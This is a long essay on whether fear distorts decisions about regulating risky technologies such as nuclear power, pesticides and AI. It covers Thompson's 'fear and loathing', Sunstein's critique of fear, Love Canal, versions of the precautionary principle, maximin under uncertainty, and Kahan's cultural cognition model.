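# Fear in Technology Policy: Whether It Distorts Decisions and Whether It Can Be Separated from Rational Analysis

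## What fear is and what separating it from analysis would mean

Fear plays a part in how governments regulate nuclear power, pesticides, artificial intelligence and other technologies that could do serious harm. Voters judge a hazard partly by how they feel about it, and lawmakers hear about those feelings. Fear is usually mixed with other emotions, often anger at a company or contempt for the people on the other side. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether such feelings make decisions worse and whether anyone could decide without them.

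American English has a name for the mixture, "fear and loathing", which comes from the journalist Hunter S. Thompson (1937–2005). On 22 November 1963, the day of President Kennedy's assassination, he wrote to the novelist William Kennedy of "the fear and loathing that is on me after today's murder". The letter is in *The Proud Highway*, a collection of his early correspondence. *The Gonif of Gonzo* (1997), the Los Angeles Times review of that collection, quotes the line. The reviewer thought Thompson had borrowed the phrase from the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, but Kierkegaard's title was *Fear and Trembling*, and Thompson said the phrase came from his own sense of fear.

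In July 1964 Hunter S. Thompson was on the floor of the Republican convention in San Francisco when Barry Goldwater, the presidential nominee, told the delegates that extremism in defence of liberty was no vice. The delegates howled and beat their chairs against the floor. *The Origins of Hunter S. Thompson's Loathing and Fear* (Timothy Denevi, The Paris Review, 2017) quotes a letter from a few months later in which Thompson remembered "actually feeling afraid because I was the only person not clapping and shouting". In the same passage he called the delegates Nazis and human garbage, but he also hoped they would win because he expected a year of Goldwater to produce a revolution.

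Thompson turned this into a method when he covered the 1972 presidential race for the magazine *Rolling Stone*. He called Hubert Humphrey, who was seeking the Democratic nomination, "a treacherous, gutless old ward-heeler". In the book that grew out of the articles, he wrote that there was "no such thing as Objective Journalism" (reprinted in The Marginalian, 2013). He allowed possible exceptions for box scores, race results and stock market tables, which anyone can check. He defended the method in his 1994 obituary of Richard Nixon, arguing that the "built-in blind spots" of objective reporting had let Nixon into the White House because he looked so good on paper (quoted in NBC DFW's *A Maddening Riddle, Hunter Thompson Believed Journalists Needed to Get Subjective*). Thompson believed, in other words, that loathing Nixon had helped him see something true that even-handed reporters missed.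 Frank Mankiewicz, chief political adviser to the Democratic candidate George McGovern, called the 1972 dispatches "the most accurate and the least factual" reporting on the campaign, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Some Kind of Journalist* (2008). Mankiewicz was hardly a neutral judge, since Thompson aimed much of his invective at McGovern's rivals.

The best-known late example is the column Thompson wrote for ESPN's website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Calcaterra's *Hunter S. Thompson nailed this one* dates the column to the following day. In the text preserved in Totally Gonzo's *Fear and Loathing in America*, Thompson wrote "We are At War now — with somebody", and he expected the war to last for the rest of his readers' lives. He called President George W. Bush "the goofy child-President" and described him as baffled by a job that fate and the oil industry had picked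 him to do.

Thompson-style emotion is feeling that a writer or voter states openly and uses to judge politics. It combines fear of some harm with contempt for the opponents who seem to be causing it. Someone can judge politics this way without thinking fear is good for people. Thompson, who trusted his own fear much more than the public's, called living in fear "an unhealthy condition" in an interview that Democracy Now! carried, and he was shocked that Americans told pollsters they would give up some freedom for more security.

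### Fear and the feelings near it

Fear is a response to a definite threat to something a person values. Anxiety is a vaguer unease, with no particular danger the person can point to. A resident who hears the siren at the local reactor feels fear, while a parent who worries at night about what AI will do to her children's working lives feels something closer to anxiety, though the line between them is not sharp. Someone who is angry blames another person for a wrong, and someone who feels contempt goes further and considers the other person not worth listening to. Grouping these together as "emotion" loses information, since experiments suggest that fear and anger can shift people's estimates of risk in opposite directions.

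Psychologists also use the word *affect* for the quick sense that something is good or bad, which may be too faint to count as a full emotion. Someone who reads "pesticide" on a label and puts the jar back may have felt no fear, only a slight aversion.

An integral emotion, such as fear of a reactor when voting on reactors, comes from the thing being decided. An incidental emotion comes from something else but still affects the decision, as when gloom over bad news from his doctor leads a man to vote against the reactor. In real cases the two are hard to distinguish. Thompson's fright on the convention floor looks integral, since a roaring crowd was breaking up the furniture around him. But Denevi also reports that Thompson had gone two nights without sleep and had recently started taking Dexedrine, an amphetamine, every day, so nobody can now say how much of his fear was about Goldwater's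 delegates.

Fear can also be accurate or mistaken. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes emotions as "judgments of value". As the Yale law professor Dan Kahan explains in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), on her account fear is the accurate judgement when a threat approaches someone's own well-being or that of another person they value. People can therefore err by feeling nothing when a threat is real, as well as by feeling terror at something harmless.

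Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous and its strength matches the danger. Integral fear isn't always fitting. A parent's fear of a safe vaccine, for example, is caused by the vaccine but is still mistaken. Fear can also be fitting without being helpful. A pilot whose engine has failed has good reason to be afraid, but she may land the plane better if she isn't.

### Risk, uncertainty and expected loss

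Judging whether a fear matches the danger requires measuring the danger. Since Frank Knight drew the distinction in 1921, economists have separated risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. A motor insurer with decades of accident records faces risk, while the first regulator of a new kind of reactor or AI system faces a good deal of uncertainty because there is no long record of past cases.

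Where the probabilities are known, the standard measure is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Take two imaginary chemical plants:

- Plant A: a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people = 10 expected deaths a year.
- Plant B: a 1-in-2 chance each year of an accident that kills 20 people = 10 expected deaths a year.

The two plants have the same expected loss, although many people would find Plant A much more frightening. Now suppose that engineers can say only that the yearly chance of disaster at Plant A is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. Its expected loss then ranges from 100 deaths a year to one death every ten years. An analyst can still calculate with a best guess, and often should, but another analyst with a different guess will get a different answer without making any error. With this much uncertainty, there may be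 no single appropriate level of fear, and both a calm reaction and a frightened one could be consistent with the evidence.

### Fast and slow thinking

Much of the argument about fear assumes that people think in two ways. Kahan takes the standard descriptions from psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. System 1 is "fast, automatic, effortless, associative, and often emotionally charged". System 2 is slower, takes effort, goes one step at a time under deliberate control, and typically applies learned rules. A shopper who recoils from the word "radiation" is using System 1, and an engineer who multiplies a failure rate by a casualty estimate is using System 2. Writers who want to keep fear out of regulation generally grant that System 1 serves people well in most situations, when they lack the time or information for anything better. But they object that it makes more mistakes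 than careful calculation, and that people who get used to it stop calculating.

This model is one of a family of similar theories, and its two systems are labels for bundles of traits, not separate parts of the brain. The traits don't always occur together. A chess master can see a good move in a second, with no particular emotion, because she has learned thousands of positions. Someone else can work slowly and methodically through every way a reactor could fail and be terrified throughout. So we can't conclude that a judgement was emotional because it was quick, or that it was made without thought because it was emotional.

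The model also leaves open what emotion does. Kahan describes an older view from neoclassical economics in which people weigh costs against benefits, as when a worker takes a dangerous job for higher wages, and emotion is only a by-product. If that were right, fear would play no part in the analysis and would not need to be separated from it. Kahan thinks the evidence that emotion shapes perceptions of risk is now too strong for this view. The dispute he takes up is whether emotion is a poor substitute for reasoning or supplies something that reasoning needs.

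### Three meanings of "separate"

A demand to separate fear from analysis can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones.

Separating fear from analysis within a person's mind means judging how dangerous something is without fear affecting the answer. Psychology can address both whether people can do this and whether they should want to. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's work on patients with damage to a brain area tied to emotion suggests that losing feeling may have drawbacks.

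Separation in procedure means that one body measures the hazard and another decides what to do about it. A scientific agency might estimate how often a type of reactor will leak, and a legislature might then decide whether the public should accept that risk. Two better-known proposals are similar but not identical. In *The Federalist*, James Madison proposed using delay to separate fear from decisions. He wanted a "temperate and respectable body of citizens" that could hold up a measure the people demanded in a moment of passion until they had calmed down. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as Kahan describes his position, would hand regulation to experts whom politicians cannot easily pressure, and those experts would do both the measuring and much of the deciding.

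Separation in justification means that fear may prompt a rule without being the reason given for it. For example, a near miss at a chemical plant frightens a minister, who orders an inspection. The inspectors find that one safety valve in fifty sticks, and the minister requires new valves. The minister would not have ordered the inspection without the fright, but the justification for the rule is the inspectors' finding, which would persuade someone who had never heard of the near miss.

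Each of these can occur without the other two. An official who must both assess a plant and rule on it, under a law that makes public alarm a sufficient ground for closure, may work out the danger calmly. But she does both jobs herself, and if she closes the plant because of the alarm, she has to give that as her reason. In a second case, inspectors who are scared of the plant count stuck valves by a fixed protocol and pass the count to a town council, which closes the plant and announces that it did so out of fear. The measuring and the deciding are separate here, though nobody is calm and fear is the stated reason. In a third case, a frightened minister tests the valves himself, sets a rule alone, and can defend it entirely from the test results. He is afraid throughout and does both jobs, but his justification doesn't depend on his fear.

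Separating fear from analysis through procedure or justification is easier than keeping fear out of people's thinking, but both approaches have a weakness. The agency that measures risks must choose whether to count only deaths or also illness, lost farmland and the cost of moving a town. That choice depends on values, so the agency makes part of the decision before it measures anything. Officials may be able to justify every rule they make, but if they inspect only the plants that frighten them, the rules as a whole will still reflect their fears.

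### Distortion, and compared with what

A decision is distorted if it departs from some standard of good judgement, so calling it distorted means little until the speaker names the standard. Death counts are the simplest candidate. They are hard to dispute and allow comparison across very different hazards, but they cover only past deaths, so they may be close to useless for a technology that has not yet had its worst accident. Expected loss also includes disasters that haven't happened, provided that someone can supply the probabilities. The remaining candidate is a person's considered values, meaning what she would choose after learning the facts and thinking them over.

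The same choice can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose a resident wants the government to close Plant A and leave Plant B open. Over ten years, Plant A has about a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would kill about 10,000 people and will otherwise kill nobody, while Plant B will probably kill about a hundred. By the death count, her fear has badly misled her. By expected loss, the plants are equal, so she has no reason to strongly prefer closing either one. But she may believe, after careful thought, that the destruction of a whole town is worse than the same number of deaths spread over a thousand years. Her fear is then consistent with her values, and an official who overrode it would need to explain why his standard was better than hers.

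People's considered values may also fail to provide an independent test of whether fear distorts their decisions. In Kahan's account, critics of emotional judgement say that it leads people away from what they think best, or at least from what they *would* think best if their judgement were unimpaired. The second standard requires someone to decide when judgement is impaired, and if being afraid is enough to count, the conclusion that fear distorts is built into the test.

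In his 2001 column, Thompson passed on an unofficial estimate of 20,000 dead and expected the final number to be higher, but the attacks killed just under 3,000 people. He also foresaw a long war without front lines and named Afghanistan and Iraq among the likely targets. Sixteen years later, HuffPost called him "amazingly prescient". This is weak evidence that frightened people forecast well, since admirers reprint the predictions that came true. It does show that someone can be badly wrong about the size of a harm and still be right about its consequences.

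Scholars are divided among three views of fear in technology policy. Sunstein and others hold that fear is a source of error, which institutions should filter out before it influences the law. Kahan, drawing on Nussbaum, holds that fear is a way of perceiving what matters to people, so an analysis that excludes it misses part of what is at stake. Others see fear as a tool that interested parties use to get the rules they want. Madison already had this suspicion when he warned of "the artful misrepresentations of interested men".

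## The first position: fear is a source of error that institutions should filter

Cass Sunstein has made the fullest case that fear leads regulators to make mistakes. He has written on the subject since the 1990s, and from 2009 to 2012 he ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argues that people who feel strong emotions focus on how bad an outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. Voters then demand protection from dramatic but improbable harms, and elected officials have a strong incentive to provide it. Sunstein judges these reactions against a standard close to expected loss, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

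The idea that institutions should filter public fear is older than the psychological research on how fear distorts judgment. Madison made his case for delay in *Federalist* No. 63, a defence of the Senate. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court a year later, argued that technocrats should have a larger role in deciding which risks the government tackles first. He described a circle in which public alarm, the reactions of Congress and the agencies' own methods reinforce one another. Sunstein adds an account of why the public's priorities go wrong.

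### Five ways to misjudge a danger

The best known of Sunstein's mechanisms is the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, even though a few dry years barely change the long-run risk.

Probability neglect is a different mistake. Someone who relies on availability estimates the probability, though perhaps poorly, while someone who neglects probability hardly estimates it at all. Experiments with electric shocks and cancer risks give the idea some support, but Sunstein admits that outside the laboratory it is usually hard to tell which mistake someone is making. The difference matters because better statistics might correct a bad estimate but will do little for a person who isn't using one.

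Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, also points to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than we like gaining the same thing. The public therefore gives far more weight to a patient harmed by a new drug than to patients who die waiting for a drug that regulators never approved. Many people also believe that nature is benevolent and that danger comes mainly from human interference. They will worry about a genetically modified tomato without asking whether an organic one has risks of its own.

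The last mechanism is neglect of side effects, which Sunstein calls "system neglect". *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a 2025 paper on AI regulation by the economist Kaivanto, gives the example of CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase them out, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poor countries. The substitutes also added to global warming. The phase-out may still have been right, but a regulator who looked only at the ozone layer would have missed these side effects.

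Only one of the five, probability neglect, is mainly about emotion, and Sunstein says that even this can happen without strong feeling. Loss aversion and neglect of side effects could mislead a calm official. So his argument is against unaided intuition in general, and an agency that got rid of fear would still face most of these errors.

### How a fear spreads: Love Canal

Individual errors would matter less if they cancelled out across a population. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) explains why they often don't. In an availability cascade, people voice a belief, others recall it more easily and find it more plausible, and so more people voice it.

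Two processes drive the cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe. In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear, whatever they privately believe. Neither process requires anyone to be irrational, since it is often sensible to follow better-informed neighbours or protect one's reputation. Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades to advance an agenda, selfish or altruistic, "availability entrepreneurs". They accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

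Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company put more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in it, covered the waste with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A school, a playground and more than 200 houses followed. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain, and local newspapers began reporting on burnt children and black sludge. Government tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

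In June 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, read the newspaper stories and started going door to door with a petition. The health department tried to calm people with figures from controlled studies but didn't explain what they meant. One mother of three sick children looked at the sheet of numbers and began crying. Residents who couldn't interpret the evidence relied on each other instead, which is the informational part of the cascade.

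That August, the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, called the site a "great and imminent peril" and tried to move out pregnant women and children under two. Gibbs asked him what the dump would do to everyone else. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared an emergency.

Within days, scientists who re-examined the evidence began to suggest that officials had overstated the danger. By then they risked their reputations by saying so, because residents and campaigners treated doubters as accessories to a cover-up. In early 1980 a study commissioned by the Justice Department reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had finished, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel of scientists appointed by Carey endorsed none of the reports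 of serious illness, but this had no visible effect on events. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years, and had allocated $13.6 billion by 1994.

The danger of the site is in dispute. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved a significant risk to anyone. They cited follow-up studies by the state health department that found no abnormal health trends, and a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 soil, air and groundwater samples that found "no evidence of environmental contamination". Gibbs, by contrast, concluded that government protects people from poisoning only when the public forces it to.

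The follow-up studies are weaker evidence than they seem. Fewer than a thousand families moved out, a small group in which to detect a rise in rare diseases, and the health of people who left can't show what would have happened if they had stayed. The EPA was also already drafting a Superfund bill when the publicity began, though Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to the law's passage. They admit that they are exploiting their readers' own reliance on availability by opening with such a vivid case.

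Another problem with relying on experts to filter public fear is that experts can also cause it. At Love Canal, the most alarming official statement came from Whalen, the state's chief health official, and a resident who heard him speak of imminent peril had good reason to be afraid. Kuran and Sunstein would reply that he was giving way to the public outcry, and that experts need protection from it for this reason. They may be right, but then expertise without independence would not have helped at Love Canal.

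### Does the precautionary principle forbid everything?

Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for proof of harm before they act. A version of it guided German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by the early 2000s the principle had appeared in at least fourteen international documents. The wording varies so much that the versions amount to different rules.

- **Weak:** The Rio Declaration of 1992 concerns threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them.
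- **Strong:** The Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists signed in 1998, calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof.
- **Super-strong (Kaivanto's term):** The president of Friends of the Earth told a Senate committee in 2002 that governments should prevent a risky activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto points out that even a criminal court does not demand this much certainty.

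Sunstein objects that the strong principle, applied consistently, rules out every option, and he calls it "literally paralyzing". For example, genetically modified crops might damage ecosystems, so the principle requires a government to ban them. But a ban might deprive poor people of cheap and nutritious food, which also threatens health, so the principle also rules out the ban. Leaving things as they are carries one or the other of these risks, and so does any compromise.

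Yet governments do use the precautionary principle to reach decisions. Sunstein argues that they can do so because they notice only some of the risks, and that the five mechanisms determine which ones. *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein 2005) treats availability as the most important mechanism and uses it to explain why different countries take precautions against different things.

A defender of the Wingspread version can reply that the statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an *activity*, and that a ban is not an activity in that sense. This gives the rule a clear direction and avoids the paralysis, but the defender then has to explain why harm from a new crop should count for more than harm from going without it. There may be good reasons, for example if the harm from the crop is irreversible or falls on people who never agreed to it. Sunstein objects that people rarely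 give such reasons and usually just feel that the new thing is the dangerous one.

The weak version is not vulnerable to this objection, and Sunstein says no reasonable person could object to the weakest forms. Kaivanto shows how it could work for AI. He compares it with the "innovation principle", promoted by industry groups in the European Union, which in its weak form asks regulators to count what society loses when they block something useful. He argues that the two are compatible because both are about the cost of mistakes. A regulator can block a product that would have been harmless or allow one that turns out to be harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI product has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful:

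- Blocking it by mistake: 90 per cent × $100 million in lost benefits = $90 million.
- Allowing it by mistake: 10 per cent × $10 billion in damage = $1 billion.

The ratio of the first figure to the second is 0.09. The regulator should block the product now if the ratio is low enough, allow it now if the ratio is high enough, and otherwise monitor it while waiting for better science. The cutoffs depend on how well the available tests can tell harmful products from harmless ones. If the tests are worthless, the regulator should block the product at any ratio below one and allow it at any ratio above one. Better tests widen the middle range, in which the regulator should wait for their results. Kaivanto's version also counts any harm that the precaution itself would cause, which Sunstein accuses the strong principle of ignoring.

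Kaivanto concedes that the result depends heavily on the inputs. A sceptic who puts the chance of harm at 0.5 per cent instead of 10 per cent gets a ratio of about 2, which reverses the recommendation if the tests are worthless. Kaivanto expects interest groups to fight over these numbers. He also thinks the method suits particular uses of AI better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list everything people might do with such a model, let alone put a value on it. The weak principle is coherent, but it does not resolve most of the disagreement about AI.

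### Fearing too little

In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) uses the title word for two errors: fearing things that pose no significant danger and neglecting serious risks. The same mechanisms can cause both. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009) observe that availability can push people towards action or inaction, depending on whether they can recall a relevant event. For example, heat waves get little public attention, while air travel worries many people.

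People also tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat the safe ones as if they carried no risk. This can be sensible for an individual, whose attention is better spent on other things than a 1-in-500,000 chance of death. But if 200 million people face that chance, about 400 of them will die, so a government should care about the risk even if no individual citizen does.

On this view, officials should sometimes add to public fear. Sunstein thinks a democratically accountable government may use vivid images of illness to put people off smoking, since statistics alone are unlikely to move them. The view also implies that the institutions that filter fear should write new rules as well as block bad ones. Writing new rules may be harder, because an agency that wants to regulate a danger nobody fears will have few allies.

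### Values but not blunders

Sunstein recommends a government that will "respond to people's reflective values, not to their blunders". In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he wants politically insulated experts to compare the costs and benefits of each rule to expose those that achieve little. When the EPA tried to ban asbestos pipe, for instance, it estimated that the ban would save three lives over thirteen years and cost between $128 million and $277 million.

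Sunstein rejects both the pure technocrat, who would ignore any fear that the facts don't support, and the populist, who would act on every fear because the public has it. If people who know the facts still care more about a risk that falls mainly on the poor, Sunstein wants the government to give that risk extra weight. If people want new rules because they think shark attacks are common, he wants the government to correct them. Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic deny that these two cases are so easy to tell apart. Their *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006) argues that a commitment to democracy forbids officials to dismiss public perceptions as mere errors of reasoning.

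Sunstein also treats fear as a harm in itself. Suppose people are terrified of a trace of arsenic in their water that is almost certainly harmless. They are suffering, and they may change their behaviour in expensive ways. He thinks the government should try to inform them first, but if that fails and a cheap filter would reassure them, it should install the filter. He acknowledges that regulating something can suggest that it must be dangerous. Even so, he includes fear in his cost-benefit analysis, though he admits that nobody has worked out how to assign it a monetary value.

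### When nobody knows the odds

Cost-benefit analysis of this kind needs probabilities, and for a new technology there may be none. This is the most serious objection to Sunstein's position, and he addresses it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024). He asks how likely AI is to cause horrific harm within fifty years, offers 10, 20, 40 and 60 per cent as possible answers, and sees no basis for choosing among them.

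Some uncertainty is manageable. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having even at the lowest estimate. Sunstein calls this break-even analysis. It fails when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. An analyst could assume that all the possibilities are equally likely, but Sunstein considers this arbitrary, since there is no more reason to believe it than any other assumption.

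Maximin is a rule that needs no probabilities. It says to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks the second. John Rawls, whose theory of justice made the rule famous, thought it suited only special situations, in which three things are true:

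1. The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to results that the chooser could hardly accept.

Gardiner uses these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle, and he adds that the threat must be realistic.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, since it would mean giving up a 99.9999 per cent chance of a wonderful life to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible one. Sunstein replies that this example includes probabilities, which are supposed to be unknown. Others, including Milton Friedman, have said that people can always be treated as if they assigned probabilities, because their choices reveal them. Sunstein answers that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers,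 and that nobody would use the probabilities implied by those choices to estimate the real ones.

He concedes more to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually at least estimate that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 per cent. He also thinks Rawls's second condition seldom holds in real disputes. Eliminating the worst outcomes of AI would mean losing what he calls "extraordinary gains" in health, safety and money, and people care about those gains.

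Sunstein therefore proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a technology might bring either $2 billion a year in net benefits or a $10 million loss, with the odds unknown. Maximin would require a ban, which would be foolish if society can easily absorb the loss. If the worst case were mass death and the benefits were modest, a ban would look much better. But a society that paid to eliminate every conceivable catastrophe might have no money left to deal with an ordinary disaster that had a 90 per cent chance of happening.

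This is a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities. It gives no answer in the hardest cases, where the possible losses and gains are both enormous, and Sunstein says that decision theory cannot settle them. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he accepts that these measures may turn out to be excessive. He names AI as an example of such a case.

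That is a large concession from Sunstein, the leading critic of precaution. He criticizes frightened people for fixing on the worst case and ignoring its probability, but this criticism doesn't apply when nobody knows the probability. He had already allowed in 2002 that attention to the worst case can be sensible in such conditions. A frightened citizen and a prudent regulator may then want the same rule for AI, but the regulator must also consider the rule's downsides, which a frightened person may not do.

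Past uses of maximin are a reason to apply it carefully. The social theorist Jon Elster applied it to nuclear power in 1983, in a book that dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options", and Gardiner applied it to genetically modified crops in 2006. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. A danger can seem incalculable mainly because it is new, and people making decisions about AI today cannot be sure whether this is true of the dangers they face.

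## The second position: fear is a way of perceiving what matters

Sunstein counts public fear among the harms a hazard causes, as an analyst might count noise or a bad smell. Martha Nussbaum, Dan Kahan and Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, treat it as possible evidence, because a frightened person may have noticed something that the analyst left out. Nussbaum thinks this is a threat to something the person cares about. Kahan thinks it is what a decision would mean for her way of life, and Roeser thinks it is a moral fact, such as that nobody asked for her consent.

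### Emotions as judgements

In *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), Nussbaum argues that fear and other emotions are judgements. As Kahan summarises her account, grief is the accurate judgement for someone who has lost a person she valued, and anger is accurate for someone who has been treated without respect.

If fear is a judgement, it can be wrong about the facts or about how much something matters. Suppose a father is terrified that a planned wind farm will give his children cancer. He is wrong about turbines, though right about how much his children matter, so good medical evidence could relieve his fear. His neighbour has lost weeks of sleep because the wind farm will spoil the view from his terrace. The neighbour may be right about the view, but he cares about it too much, and someone would need to persuade him that other things matter more.

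Feeling nothing can also be a mistake. In *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation* (2008), Huang recalls the presidential debate in which Michael Dukakis was asked whether he would want the death penalty for the killer if his wife were raped and murdered. Dukakis answered without passion, which Huang calls an infamous example of an inappropriate emotional reaction. On Nussbaum's account, his judgement would be at fault as well as his manner, because he answered as if nothing he valued were at stake.

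Nussbaum and Sunstein could agree about many cases, for example that terror of a harmless trace of arsenic is a mistake. They are more likely to disagree about a resident who knows the odds of an accident and is still very afraid, since her fear may correctly reflect how much she would lose. But this kind of fear starts from a person's own life, so the resident fears for her town and family and may feel nothing for strangers who live downwind of a coal plant. Her fear could be entirely accurate and still be a poor guide to national energy policy.

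### Kahan's three models

Kahan's 2008 article compares three models of how people judge risk. In the rational weigher model, the older economic view, emotion is only a by-product. Its supporters want the government to leave most risks to the market and step in mainly when someone imposes a risk on third parties. Kahan rejects the model because people tend to fit their risk estimates to their feelings.

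Kahan calls Sunstein's view the irrational weigher model, in which people fall back on a feeling that then distorts any further thinking.

Kahan prefers the cultural evaluator model, in which people often judge what it would mean for the law to declare an activity dangerous, and whether this would honour or insult their values, instead of weighing costs and benefits. They make this judgment through emotion. Egalitarians, who dislike differences in wealth and status, readily believe that industry is damaging the environment because the belief fits their criticism of commerce. Individualists, who prize markets and private choice, tend to dismiss the same dangers. Hierarchists respect traditional authority and worry about drug dealing and other behaviour that defies traditional norms.

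The same news can therefore make people afraid of opposite things. After a school shooting, egalitarians focus on the dead children and become more worried about guns. Hierarchists and individualists focus on the teachers, who could not legally bring guns to school, and become more worried about gun control. The availability heuristic explains why a vivid event affects people's estimates of risk, but it doesn't explain why different people remember different parts of it.

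Kahan's research group also surveyed people who opposed stricter gun laws, and 87 per cent of them agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Sunstein might say that these people are neglecting the numbers, but Kahan would say that they never based their view on the numbers. The survey question was hypothetical, though, and an opponent of gun control can easily dismiss a benefit he doesn't believe in.

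Kahan concedes that most of the evidence fits both his model and Sunstein's. He gives particular weight to an experiment on nanotechnology in which feelings had more influence on people who knew more about the technology, but he doesn't consider that result conclusive either.

Kahan's argument about experts depends on the cultural model. A nuclear engineer knows much better than a voter how often waste containers leak. But some voters object to leaving poisonous waste to people not yet born. An analyst can estimate the probability that a later generation will find a solution and add it to the cost-benefit calculation, but these voters will still object. Risk experts, Kahan writes, have "no special insight on the cultural values society's laws should express". He also cites evidence that scientists' own risk estimates vary with their feelings and politics, much as the public's do.

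Kahan does not conclude that the public should always get its way. A patient might demand to know whether his surgeon has HIV while calmly accepting many larger risks of the same operation. Kahan suggests that this fear may express condemnation of people the patient considers deviant. A cost-benefit analyst would see only a request for information and might see no harm in granting it, but an official who recognised the value behind the fear might have a reason to refuse.

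This defence of emotion makes a large concession. If an egalitarian's fear of a reactor reflects what nuclear power means to egalitarians, officials can learn about egalitarians from it but not about the reactor. Kahan accepts that people of every culture have a common interest in avoiding disease and environmental disaster, so they still need sound facts. He thinks they will accept those facts more readily if they can do so without going against their own group. Tradable pollution permits, for example, made clean air rules acceptable to people who favour markets.

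### The exchange with Sunstein

The cultural model had its first big test in a dispute over Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*. Kahan, Slovic, Donald Braman and John Gastil (2005) objected in their review, *Fear of Democracy*, that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group.

They argued first that Sunstein's theory could not explain who disagrees with whom. If everyone uses the same mental shortcuts, everyone should make roughly the same mistakes. Yet the public is split over nuclear power, guns and climate change, and experts disagree too. *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* similarly argues that nothing in the irrational weigher model implies that people with one set of values are more prone to bias than people with another.

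They also objected to Sunstein's politics. If a citizen's fear expresses her idea of a good society, experts who dismiss the fear as a blunder also dismiss that idea. But they offered a defence of Sunstein that he had not made himself. Arguments over whose values the law should endorse can be bitter and illiberal, and cost-benefit analysis may prevent them by keeping those values out of sight. In *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), a post on the blog Balkinization, Kahan suggested that this might be the decisive argument for Sunstein's programme. The argument is uncomfortable for a democrat because cost-benefit analysis would serve this purpose best if citizens didn't realise that they were disagreeing about values.

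In his reply, *Misfearing*, Sunstein agreed that culture affects what people believe, but he considered this another product of bounded rationality, meaning reasoning by rules of thumb that sometimes go wrong. People who believe whatever their friends believe, or whatever suits their politics, can still be mistaken. So he still distinguished between people's values, which officials must respect, and their errors of fact, which officials may ignore.

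Sunstein also questioned what the surveys measured. Asking people whether a risk is "serious" mixes fact and value. Two people might agree that a pesticide kills ten people a year, while only one of them calls this serious, because she thinks no company has the right to kill anybody. Their answers differ even though culture has not changed what either believes about the pesticide. He added that most risks do not divide people along cultural lines. For example, egalitarians and individualists agree that a gas leak should be fixed.

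Kahan and Slovic answered that bounded rationality cannot explain cultural cognition. They said the law should sometimes give weight to beliefs that come from cultural cognition, which they treated as a separate question. This modest claim leaves officials to work out which of these beliefs deserve weight.

Neither side had yet tested whether cultural disagreement comes from quick, unreflective thinking. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), the published version of a talk by Kahan, describes the next ten years of research. If Sunstein was right, the people most inclined to careful reasoning should have agreed most with the experts and with one another. In several studies, Kahan and his colleagues found that these people were the *most* divided over climate change, fracking and carrying concealed handguns. He concluded that people use all the reasoning ability they have to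 protect the beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

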